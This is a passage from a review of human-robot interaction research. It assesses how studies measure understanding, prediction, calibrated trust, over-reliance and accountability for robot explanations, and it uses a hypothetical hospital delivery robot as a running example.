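Participants rated the robot as more dependable with the middle version than with the version that left out the route (p = 0.047). Correcting for three comparisons raises the p-value to 0.134, which is no longer significant.

Even this correction is lenient, because it allows for only the three comparisons on that one statement. The questionnaire had 21 statements, so there were 63 possible comparisons, about three of which would fall below 0.05 by chance. With m = 63, the corrected value would be 0.95. That correction is too strict because the comparisons aren't independent, since people who find the robot dependable will probably agree with similar statements too. The result is still clearly weak, but Young and colleagues present it as a difference between the versions.

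They also found a correlation of 0.949 between satisfaction and trust, and suggest that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But people gave both ratings at the same time, and it is at least as likely that both mostly reflected how much they liked the robot. Some of the trust statements were about how well the robot communicated, so their overlap with satisfaction isn't surprising.

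The ratings were also a poor check on whether the explanations were true. Both versions that used the route, including the best-rated one, sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One sighted participant noticed a mismatch and was less satisfied as a result, but both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot more because it sounded so confident.

The sighted participants may have been poor substitutes for the visually impaired people the robot is meant to guide. They found comments every two seconds excessive, while the visually impaired participants reported no such problem. Ten of the 12 participants were sighted, so the low average for the frequent version mostly reflects their opinions.

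### Asking people to predict the robot

Asking people what a robot will do next tests their comprehension more directly than asking how satisfied they are with an explanation, because predicting the robot is part of comprehending it. Their predictions can also be checked against what the robot does, unlike their reports of satisfaction.

Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026), in *HiBRIDGE*, used both approaches. HiBRIDGE is software for a robot that talks with small groups. At each turn it chooses whether to address one person or everyone, and what kind of thing to say, such as a question or an answer. A "flat" version makes both choices in one step, and a "hierarchical" version makes them in stages. The researchers fitted decision trees that imitate each version and had a language model turn the trees' paths into explanations. They then recruited 20 people online, who watched 14 clips of the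 robot talking to two people and did three tasks:

1. They watched six clips with explanations and rated the explanations. On Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, the hierarchical ones averaged 3.59 and the flat ones 3.34, which was not a significant difference.
2. They watched four clips that paused just before the robot spoke. They read an explanation of what it was about to do, with the answer blanked out, and chose whom it would address and what kind of thing it would say.
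3. They watched four more paused clips and made the same predictions without an explanation. They then saw a hierarchical and a flat explanation side by side and chose the better one. They chose the hierarchical one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times, a significant difference. In the other 12 cases, they chose both or neither.

People preferred the hierarchical explanations, but they predicted what the robot would do about equally well with these, with flat explanations and with no explanation. The hierarchical explanations didn't measurably help even in the second task, where each explanation was about the decision people had to guess. If the study had measured only preferences, the hierarchical explanations would have looked like a clear success.

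The explanations may still have been useful. Each participant made only two predictions with each kind, or 40 in total, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of 15 percentage points. Nigro and colleagues point out that several replies can be reasonable at the same moment in a conversation, which makes the robot hard to predict. The study also had no true control group, because everyone had already read six explanations in the first task and could have learned from them.

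Prediction tests can also reveal differences that trust ratings miss. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked them to choose its next action from six options. When the robot gave no signal, people were right about 14 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, but they still rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When it displayed text, they were right about 88 per cent of the time. Yet their trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the signals.

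The robot's display might read "TURNING LEFT" when one of the answer options was "Turn Left". Such a question is a good test of whether people can read a signal, but it can't show whether they have learned how the robot behaves. Testing that means asking them to predict its behaviour in new situations without the signal.

Even a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a good mental model. The night nurse could predict what the robot would do without knowing why. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people ran a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly. They therefore recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. They also recommend using at least one other method, such as having people draw a diagram of how the system works. Analysing the answers takes time, but Hoffman and colleagues think 10 to 12 representative participants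 can be enough for this part of a study.

### A prediction test for the delivery robot

A hospital could test the delivery robot's messages as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

1. It recruits 80 nurses who have never worked with the robot and assigns them at random to two groups of 40.
2. Both groups watch the same 16 clips of the robot changing its plans. One group hears its messages, such as "A bed is blocking the way, so I am taking the other lift." The control group sees the same behaviour without the messages.
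3. Both groups watch 12 new clips without messages. Each clip pauses when the robot stops, and the nurses choose what it will do next: take another lift, go to its charger, return to the pharmacy or wait. They also give a reason and rate their confidence.

Each option is the right answer in three of the new clips, so a nurse who guesses, or who always gives the same answer, will score about 3 out of 12. The clips have to show whatever the robot is reacting to, such as the bed or the robot's battery light, or nobody could do better than guessing. Eight clips show situations like those in the first set. The other four combine possible causes in new ways, such as a low battery and a bed that leaves room to pass.

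| Average number correct | Guessing | Control group | Group that heard messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar situations (8 clips) | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| New combinations (4 clips) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| All clips (12) | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

Nurses who saw the messages got 4.8 more answers right than they would have by guessing. Nurses in the control group got 2.4 more than guessing just by watching the robot, so the messages account for only the other 2.4. Without a control group, the hospital might credit the messages with all 4.8. If the standard deviation in each group is 2, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the messages' benefit runs from 1.5 to 3.3 correct answers.

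The new combinations show more clearly what the nurses learned. Those in the control group had seen what the robot usually does when there is a bed in the corridor, but this didn't help them when its battery was also low. Those who had heard the messages did better, though they still got almost half of these clips wrong. The nurses' reasons also matter, because a nurse can correctly predict that the robot will go to its charger but wrongly think it does so because the bed is in the way.

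To measure joint performance, the hospital could also ask the nurses whether they would wait or fetch the medicines themselves, then time real deliveries with the messages switched on and off. Hoffman and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with a system whose explanations are disabled. Delivery times also depend on staffing and how busy the lifts are, so the hospital would need many deliveries to detect a modest benefit. It would have to decide beforehand how large a benefit would justify interrupting people.

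### Measuring calibrated trust

To measure calibrated trust, researchers have to include trials in which the robot is wrong. If it is always right, someone who trusts it blindly will get a perfect score.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI. They conclude that trust ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it simply because it agrees with them. Researchers can instead count two kinds of mistake:

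over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. This leaves out advice that people would have agreed with anyway. It also requires participants to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A nurse can rarely answer first with the delivery robot, because she usually learns of its decision when it turns round.

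*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why the mistakes should be counted separately. The researchers asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them AI advice that was right 75 per cent of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
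| Made the right decision overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

With explanations, people followed right advice more often but were no better at catching wrong advice. They caught slightly less of it, though that difference could easily be chance. The overall gain therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people judge the advice. The gain also depends on how often the advice is right. If people had behaved the same way with advice that was right only a quarter of the time, explanations would have reduced the proportion of right decisions from 47.5 to 46.9 per cent.

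Another common test, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), is to vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. They should rely less on a robot that is right 60 per cent of the time than on one that is right 90 per cent. But they could do this by being more suspicious of everything the worse robot does, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

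For the delivery robot, researchers could show nurses 40 decisions, ten of them wrong, and let them accept or overrule each one. In one of the wrong trials, the robot might turn back at a bed that leaves it plenty of room to pass. The nurse must be able to see the gap; otherwise the trial would measure only how suspicious nurses are of the robot in general. The robot should also explain its wrong decisions as plausibly as its right ones. If it explained only the right ones, nurses could identify the wrong ones by the missing explanation.

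What researchers tell participants can also affect the result. Before people used their driving simulator, Silva and colleagues told them that wrong advice always pointed the opposite way from the best route, so anyone who recognised wrong advice knew which way to go. A nurse who realises that the robot is wrong about a bed still has to work out what it should do instead, and nobody has warned her to expect a mistake that day. Her trust may therefore be less well calibrated at work than in an experiment like this.

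### Videos, novelty and students

Many of these experiments use videos because live robots are unpredictable. *M2HRI* (2026) showed recordings to 105 people so that they would all see exactly the same behaviour. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used a live robot, and its main results exclude five of 29 sessions in which communication between the person and the robot broke down severely. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to compare two ways of interacting, and the paper also reports an analysis of all the sessions. But the main results leave out the kind of breakdown that nurses would have to deal with when using a robot at work.

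Videos can also make explanations seem more effective than they would be in person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may do this for text and speech. A participant at a computer looks straight at the robot's display, while a nurse may be behind the robot, talking to a patient. A sensible approach is to compare many versions of a message on video, then test the best one or two on the ward. However, field tests are less common than laboratory experiments. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots that use language models, counted 58 papers with laboratory experiments and 17 with field deployments.

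Users may also pay more attention to a new robot than they will after a month. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) found that 14 of 18 laboratory studies and 11 of 20 field studies consisted of a single interaction. Short studies are particularly bad at detecting overtrust. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most important case is someone who has come to trust a robot too much after many uneventful handovers, and that a single session can't reveal this. The misplaced confidence that staff developed on the geriatric ward supports this concern.

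Trust can change within a single session, so it matters when researchers measure it. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better if it had explained. The study needed ratings both straight after the refusal and at the end to detect the fall and the benefit of the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues suggest repeating a few of the trust questions during a study and using the full scale less often, to avoid tiring people.

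The participants are often not the people who will use the robot. *ExpressMM* (2026) reports ratings from 23 students who watched a demonstration during a mechatronics course and probably knew more about robots than most nurses do. Twenty of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers. Testing with these participants can show whether a message is easy to understand, but not whether a nurse with six patients has time to listen to it.

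### Testing accountability

Of Hoffman and colleagues' measures, the "glitch detector" task, also called accident-error analysis, comes closest to testing whether a robot is accountable, though none tests this directly. In this task, people look for mistakes that researchers have planted in an explanation, which is the same skill an investigator needs when a robot's log contains a false reason.

The RoboTIPS trials came closer, but they had no comparison group. In a stronger experiment, researchers would stage several incidents with known causes, such as a late delivery caused by a low battery, and give three groups of investigators different evidence. The first group would get only witness statements, the second would also get a log of the robot's sensor readings and decisions, and the third would get all of this plus the robot's recorded reasons. Researchers could then compare how many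 investigators in each group found the right cause and how long they took.

Some of the recorded reasons should be false, to show whether investigators check them against the sensor readings or just copy them into their reports. In other incidents, the log should lack the evidence needed to identify the cause, as it did for the scuffle in the exoskeleton trial. The correct finding would then be that the cause can't be determined from the log, and an investigator who confidently named one would be wrong.

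Such an experiment would measure how useful the log is, but not whether anyone will take responsibility for what it shows. A hospital could test this by staging a late delivery, sending questions to the supplier's named contact and checking whether it gets proper answers before the robot overwrites its log. It could also have the incident panel order the robot off a ward and check whether the order is carried out.

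## What experiments show about the effects of explanations

Experiments suggest that explanations can help people understand a robot but don't reliably make people trust it more or work with it better. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) found that people who read a robot's full explanation were sometimes less sure it had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Many experiments couldn't detect such a failure because they compare one explanation with another, without a group that receives none. These experiments can help designers choose what a robot should say, but they can't show whether it should explain itself at all.

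### Understanding

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Robot transparency*, tested their proposal from a year earlier that a robot should report its goals and progress as it works. Untrained people find it hard to work out a robot's behaviour just by watching it. A live graphical display of the robot's decision-making significantly improved their understanding, and so did having a robot say aloud what it was doing. This supports having robots explain what they are doing rather than stay silent, although a busy nurse may have less time to watch a display than someone who has come to observe a robot.

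Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied how much an explanation should contain. They tested MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles, on 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles. Each person watched three videos in which an operator asked why a vehicle was or wasn't doing something. The researchers varied how many possible reasons MIRIAM gave and how detailed they were. A brief reason might be that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix. The detailed version added that it did this at the start of a survey to collect better data.

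After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding. They rated their trust once, at the end.

| What MIRIAM gave (7 people each) | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |
| Several reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |

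Giving several brief reasons produced significantly higher ratings of understanding than either alternative, but the differences in trust weren't significant. Giving only one reason may have done badly because the most likely reason changed during the second video as more data arrived. People who had seen a single reason then saw MIRIAM replace it with another, while the others had known about both possibilities from the start.

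These results are weaker than the word "significant" suggests. Each group had only seven people, and the analysis appears to treat each person's three ratings as independent. Participants also judged their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right.

In a driving study with 101 participants, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues compared several types of explanation for an autonomous car's behaviour (*Towards Accountability*). The type mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions. They concluded that causal explanations, especially contrastive ones, can improve accountability. According to Winikoff's summary of related driving research by Omeiza, people given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

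That finding is encouraging for incident panels, which decide who should answer for an accident. A panel that reads "The car braked late because its camera was dirty" would know to look to whoever maintains the camera, which it wouldn't learn from a general account of how the car brakes. But if the cause was a software fault, that explanation would lead the panel to the wrong people.

More recent studies have been less encouraging. Explanations made no measurable difference in Nigro and colleagues' small prediction test. In Winikoff's trial, contrastive explanations led to higher self-rated understanding than full ones in only one of six situations (p = 0.041, or 0.22 after correcting for six comparisons). The early finding that live reports help untrained observers may well be right, but it doesn't show that any reasonable explanation would help.

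### Performance

A robot that gets stuck often has to ask someone nearby for help, and whether that person succeeds is a more direct measure of the request's quality than their opinion of it. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests in an online game with 240 people. Sixty-two of them played the robot and wrote requests for help. The other 178 acted on the requests without being able to ask questions first, for instance by driving a robot to a hidden goal, connecting two of its parts or fetching an object.

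Ekpo and colleagues gave 53 of these listeners information about the task, such as labels on the robot's parts, and withheld it from the other 125. The informed listeners succeeded in 76.2 per cent of trials and the uninformed ones in 47.9 per cent. Some of this gap arose because the two groups didn't receive exactly the same requests. On the 321 requests that both groups received, the informed listeners succeeded in 76.9 per cent of trials and the uninformed ones in 60.1 per cent.

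The repair task shows most clearly how wording can matter. The parts had made-up names, such as "Vornak", and only informed listeners could see these names on the screen.

| How the request identified the parts | Number of requests | Success of informed listeners | Success of uninformed listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
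| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

A request that used only names was nearly useless to people who didn't know those names. A visitor would have the same problem if the delivery robot asked them to clean its lidar, a laser distance scanner, rather than to wipe the black dome on its top.

The best wording for a mixed audience depends on how many listeners are likely to be informed. If these percentages held in general, giving both names and visible features would work better than giving visible features alone only when more than 58 per cent of listeners were informed, which is plausible in a robot workshop but not in a hospital corridor. However, the advantage of leaving the names out could easily be an accident, because people chose how to write their own requests, and those who described the parts by colour and shape may also have written more clearly in other ways.

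Ekpo and colleagues then had three language models write 24 requests and tested the requests on 70 listeners. Informed listeners still did better, succeeding in 73.9 per cent of trials compared with 57.5 per cent for uninformed listeners. The uninformed listeners did better than those in the first study on all four tasks, but the researchers ran the two studies separately, so the models' writing may not be the reason.

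Closing the gap between informed and uninformed listeners can leave the informed ones worse off. The researchers also compared two automatic ways of choosing one human-written request for each of the game's eight scenes. A method that considered only the task chose requests with success rates of 87.5 per cent for informed listeners and 25 per cent for uninformed ones. A method that also predicted whether a typical listener would succeed scored 62.5 per cent for both groups. The average across the two groups rose only from 56 to 62.5 per cent, because informed listeners did worse. A robot could avoid this trade-off if it knew who was listening, or if it gave the name and the description in separate sentences so that people could ignore the one they didn't need.

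The study shows that a request has to suit the listener's knowledge. It had no silent robot for comparison and did not test the minimal request "Help me" on any listeners, so it does not show how much better a good request is than a bare one.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, did include a bare request. They studied a robot arm that learns to carry a mug across a table from people who guide it by hand. The arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid people and the laptop. A person concentrating on the mug may pass the laptop at varying distances, and the arm then can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person just wasn't paying attention to it. In simplified form, the difficulty is:

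influence on the demonstration = importance to the person × attention while demonstrating

If the person pays no attention to the laptop, it has no influence on the demonstration, however important it is. The arm's software therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives that feature more weight, on the assumption that the person was paying attention to it.

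Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each also gave demonstrations after a request alone and, separately, after watching the arm carry the mug along the path it currently rated best. The researchers then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the arm's choice of path, on a scale where the difference between the best and worst available paths was 1.

| What the arm did before the demonstrations | Average change in score |
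|---|---|
| Only asked for them | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named what it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better, but only this condition used the new way of weighting the demonstrations. Without the weighting, the score after an explanation changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three, the explanation still did best, but the differences were no longer significant. The gain seems to come mostly from combining the explanation with software that makes use of it. This is a reasonable way to build a robot, because there is little reason to assume that someone was thinking about the laptop unless the robot has just mentioned it. But the result isn't good evidence that the explanation led people to give better demonstrations. The gain was also only about 2 per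 cent of the scale.

Explaining the problem didn't make teaching the arm feel significantly easier either. People had to move the same arm across the same table in each condition, and they rated their workload at 25.6 with the explanation, 28.1 with only the request and 28.3 after watching the path.

### Trust and acceptance

A security robot that tells people to leave a building needs them to accept its authority. In *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), Xin Ye and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan examined whether two kinds of fairness affect people's trust in such robots. Interactional fairness concerns how the robot treats people, including whether it explains itself, and distributive fairness concerns whether people get what they are due. Clear explanations and consistent rule enforcement increased trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's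 *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026).

Gaining trust is a good reason for a security robot to explain itself, but more trust isn't always better. Suppose a hospital robot tells a mother that visiting hours are over, even though parents of sick children are allowed to stay. A clear explanation might persuade her to leave, while a more suspicious visitor would have asked a nurse and learned that she could stay. Telling the mother whom to contact if she disagreed would make the robot more accountable.

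Explanations appear to have less effect once a robot has lost people's trust. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes research by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which a robot made repeated mistakes and tried to regain people's trust. After three mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored it. The two researchers also combined the results of earlier trust-repair experiments in a meta-analysis. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that they found a statistically significant effect, which Esterwood called "so small that it's not practically meaningful". That effect is for all repair methods combined, so explanations alone might do somewhat better or worse.

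This is compatible with the result of Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, in which explaining a refusal did help trust to recover. A robot that refuses once for a good reason hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and its explanation can show this. After three mistakes, though, people are right to be wary of a robot even if it explains the third. Esterwood worries that a robot that has improved may never get the chance to prove it. He recommends that a robot confirm it has mastered a task before it tries to win back someone's trust.

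### Explaining compared with silence

Winikoff's trial is the most direct test of whether a robot should explain at all, because one group received no explanations. The other two groups received full or contrastive explanations. A program generated these from a BDI agent's goals and plans, and the researcher put them into English.

Winikoff illustrates the difference with an agent that wants coffee. It can get some from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. The agent fetches its own card. A full explanation of this has six parts:

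- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann wasn't in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the robot fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the contrastive explanation needs only the second and fifth parts of the full explanation. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even when the full one grew well beyond ten parts.

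The trial used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. Participants read about the situation and what the machine did, then the explanation if their group received one. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people, about 35 in each group. The table shows their median trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Machine | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
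|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

(Another passage in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way.)

People trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. However, neither kind changed trust significantly compared with giving no explanation. Contrastive explanations were therefore a better choice than full ones, but there is no good evidence that they were worth adding.

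Full explanations may have done harm. Winikoff also asked people whether the machine had done what it should. In two of the six situations, those who read the full explanation were significantly less likely to think so than those who read none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). These p-values appear to be corrected for the comparisons between the three groups but not for the six situations. Applying the same correction as before would raise them to 0.06 and 0.07, so it is reasonable to suspect harm, but the results don't establish it.

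Winikoff suggests that an explanation that is too long or complicated can reduce trust and confidence. An explanation might also reduce trust by giving people more to disagree with. Someone who would otherwise have accepted the coffee agent's choice might object on learning that it prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If that objection is reasonable, the lower trust would be a sign that the explanation had worked.

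The design also made giving no explanation look better than it would on a ward. Everyone first read a description of the situation, so people who got no explanation could often work out the reason for themselves. A nurse at the far end of a corridor can't see the bed blocking the robot's way, so she would have to guess. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions didn't match. Some may have been careless, but others may have changed their minds between situations, which the trial should have measured.

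The trial is therefore a good argument against long explanations of things people can already see, but a much weaker one against telling them things they couldn't otherwise know.

### Overtrust

The pancake robot and the drone behaved sensibly, so it was good for people to trust them. But an explanation that increases trust can also lead people to follow a robot that is wrong.

This problem may have appeared in some of the experiments described earlier. Explanations didn't help people catch wrong advice about used cars, and Silva and colleagues' driving assistant led people to accept more wrong advice when it simply followed their preferences. Both visually impaired users of the robotic guide dog trusted it more because it sounded confident, although some of its announcements were false. Two people's comments can't show that false explanations cause overtrust, but a blind person following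 a robot can't easily check what it says.

People can also overtrust a robot after seeing it fail. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports on a virtual-reality study, led by the University of California, Merced, in which a robot guided people through a burning building. Nearly three in five followed it into mortal danger, even though they had watched it lose its way and admit its mistakes. The danger was simulated, and some people may have been curious about what would happen, but the result still counts against the hope that people will stop relying on a robot once they know it makes mistakes.

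A robot could also state its limits before people rely on it, rather than only admitting mistakes afterwards. This could help if the statement tells people when to be careful, but a general warning is less useful. Suppose a delivery robot makes 40 decisions, ten of them wrong, and nurses accept them all. If the robot adds "I may be wrong" to every message and nurses respond by overruling a random fifth of its decisions, they will catch two of the wrong ones but also overrule six of the right ones. If it instead says "I can't tell whether I will fit past this bed" only when that is true, a nurse can look at the gap and decide.

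The robot arm experiment provides some evidence that telling people about a robot's specific limits can direct their attention, and that this helps them find a fault more than seeing the robot's behaviour does. When the arm named the feature it was unsure about, most people reported concentrating on that feature in their demonstrations. When it only showed its current path, they often misidentified the problem.

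But people also became less consistent about the features the arm didn't mention, which suggests they took less care over them. This did little harm in the experiment because the researchers made sure the arm always named the right feature. A robot that states one limit but fails to detect another could make people less careful about the undetected one. The self-driving car whose planner ignored a cyclist could not have warned its safety driver, because its software had no record that anything was wrong.

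Confidence labels may not be enough either. Every explanation in Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' study had a label such as "medium confidence". People who received a single reason still gave the lowest ratings for understanding and trust, although the label should have prepared them for the reason to change. The study didn't test explanations without labels, so the labels may have helped a little.

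Given these results, telling users about a robot's limits is a sensible precaution, especially when they can check the problem themselves. But the results don't show that it prevents overtrust. A proper test would measure both over-reliance and under-reliance on the same faulty robot, with and without telling users its limits.

### Why the results conflict

People's prior knowledge accounts for some of the disagreement between these studies. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compare their results with a 2013 study of music recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which the most detailed and complete explanations worked best. The music listeners needed no special training, but the underwater-vehicle specialists probably knew most of the details already and had to read through them to reach anything new. In a study by Kaptein and colleagues that Winikoff cites, explanations even made people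 less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because people already had the information in them.

How much an explanation helps depends on the task, because people can sometimes find the missing information themselves. In Ekpo and colleagues' game, when listeners had to connect two robot parts, the odds of success were 12.9 times higher for those who were informed than for those who weren't. When they had to fetch an object, the odds were only 1.4 times higher, a difference that could be chance. Listeners could find out which room they were in by walking into it, but they couldn't tell what a Vornak was by looking at it. Similarly, an explanation from the delivery robot should matter more when the pharmacy has cancelled an order than when the nurse can see a bed blocking the corridor.

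Risk may change how people use an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues found that the type of explanation mattered mostly in emergencies and collisions, when people have a strong reason to ask what went wrong. But someone answering questions about a collision has more time to compare causes than a passenger who has two seconds to react, so the best explanation for an investigation could be too long to use during an emergency. Most of the studies also put participants at no risk. Someone who reads about a search-and-rescue drone, for example, can give it a low trust score without affecting anyone's rescue.

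Which explanations work best can depend on when understanding is measured. The underwater-vehicle specialists who received one detailed reason at a time gave the lowest average ratings for understanding how the vehicles work, but their ratings rose over the three videos and finished higher than those of either other group. With seven people in a group, this may be due to chance, but a study with only one video would not have shown the rise. People who use a robot every day have time to learn how it works from a series of small explanations, while a visitor may get only one message.

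Finally, researchers can reach different conclusions about the same explanation by measuring different things. Winikoff's participants preferred contrastive explanations in two situations and full ones in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two, yet they trusted both machines more when the explanations were contrastive. One contrastive explanation they disliked gave the reason the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which was probably what they wanted to know.

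Trust ratings also depend partly on how much a person trusts technology in general. In the same trial, this general trust correlated with trust in the machines at 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. Each group had only about 35 people, so a few with high trust in technology could noticeably raise its score. Preferences can be just as misleading. Of the 12 people who taught the robot arm, five preferred to hear what it was unsure about and five preferred to watch its current path, even though watching often left them working on the wrong problem.
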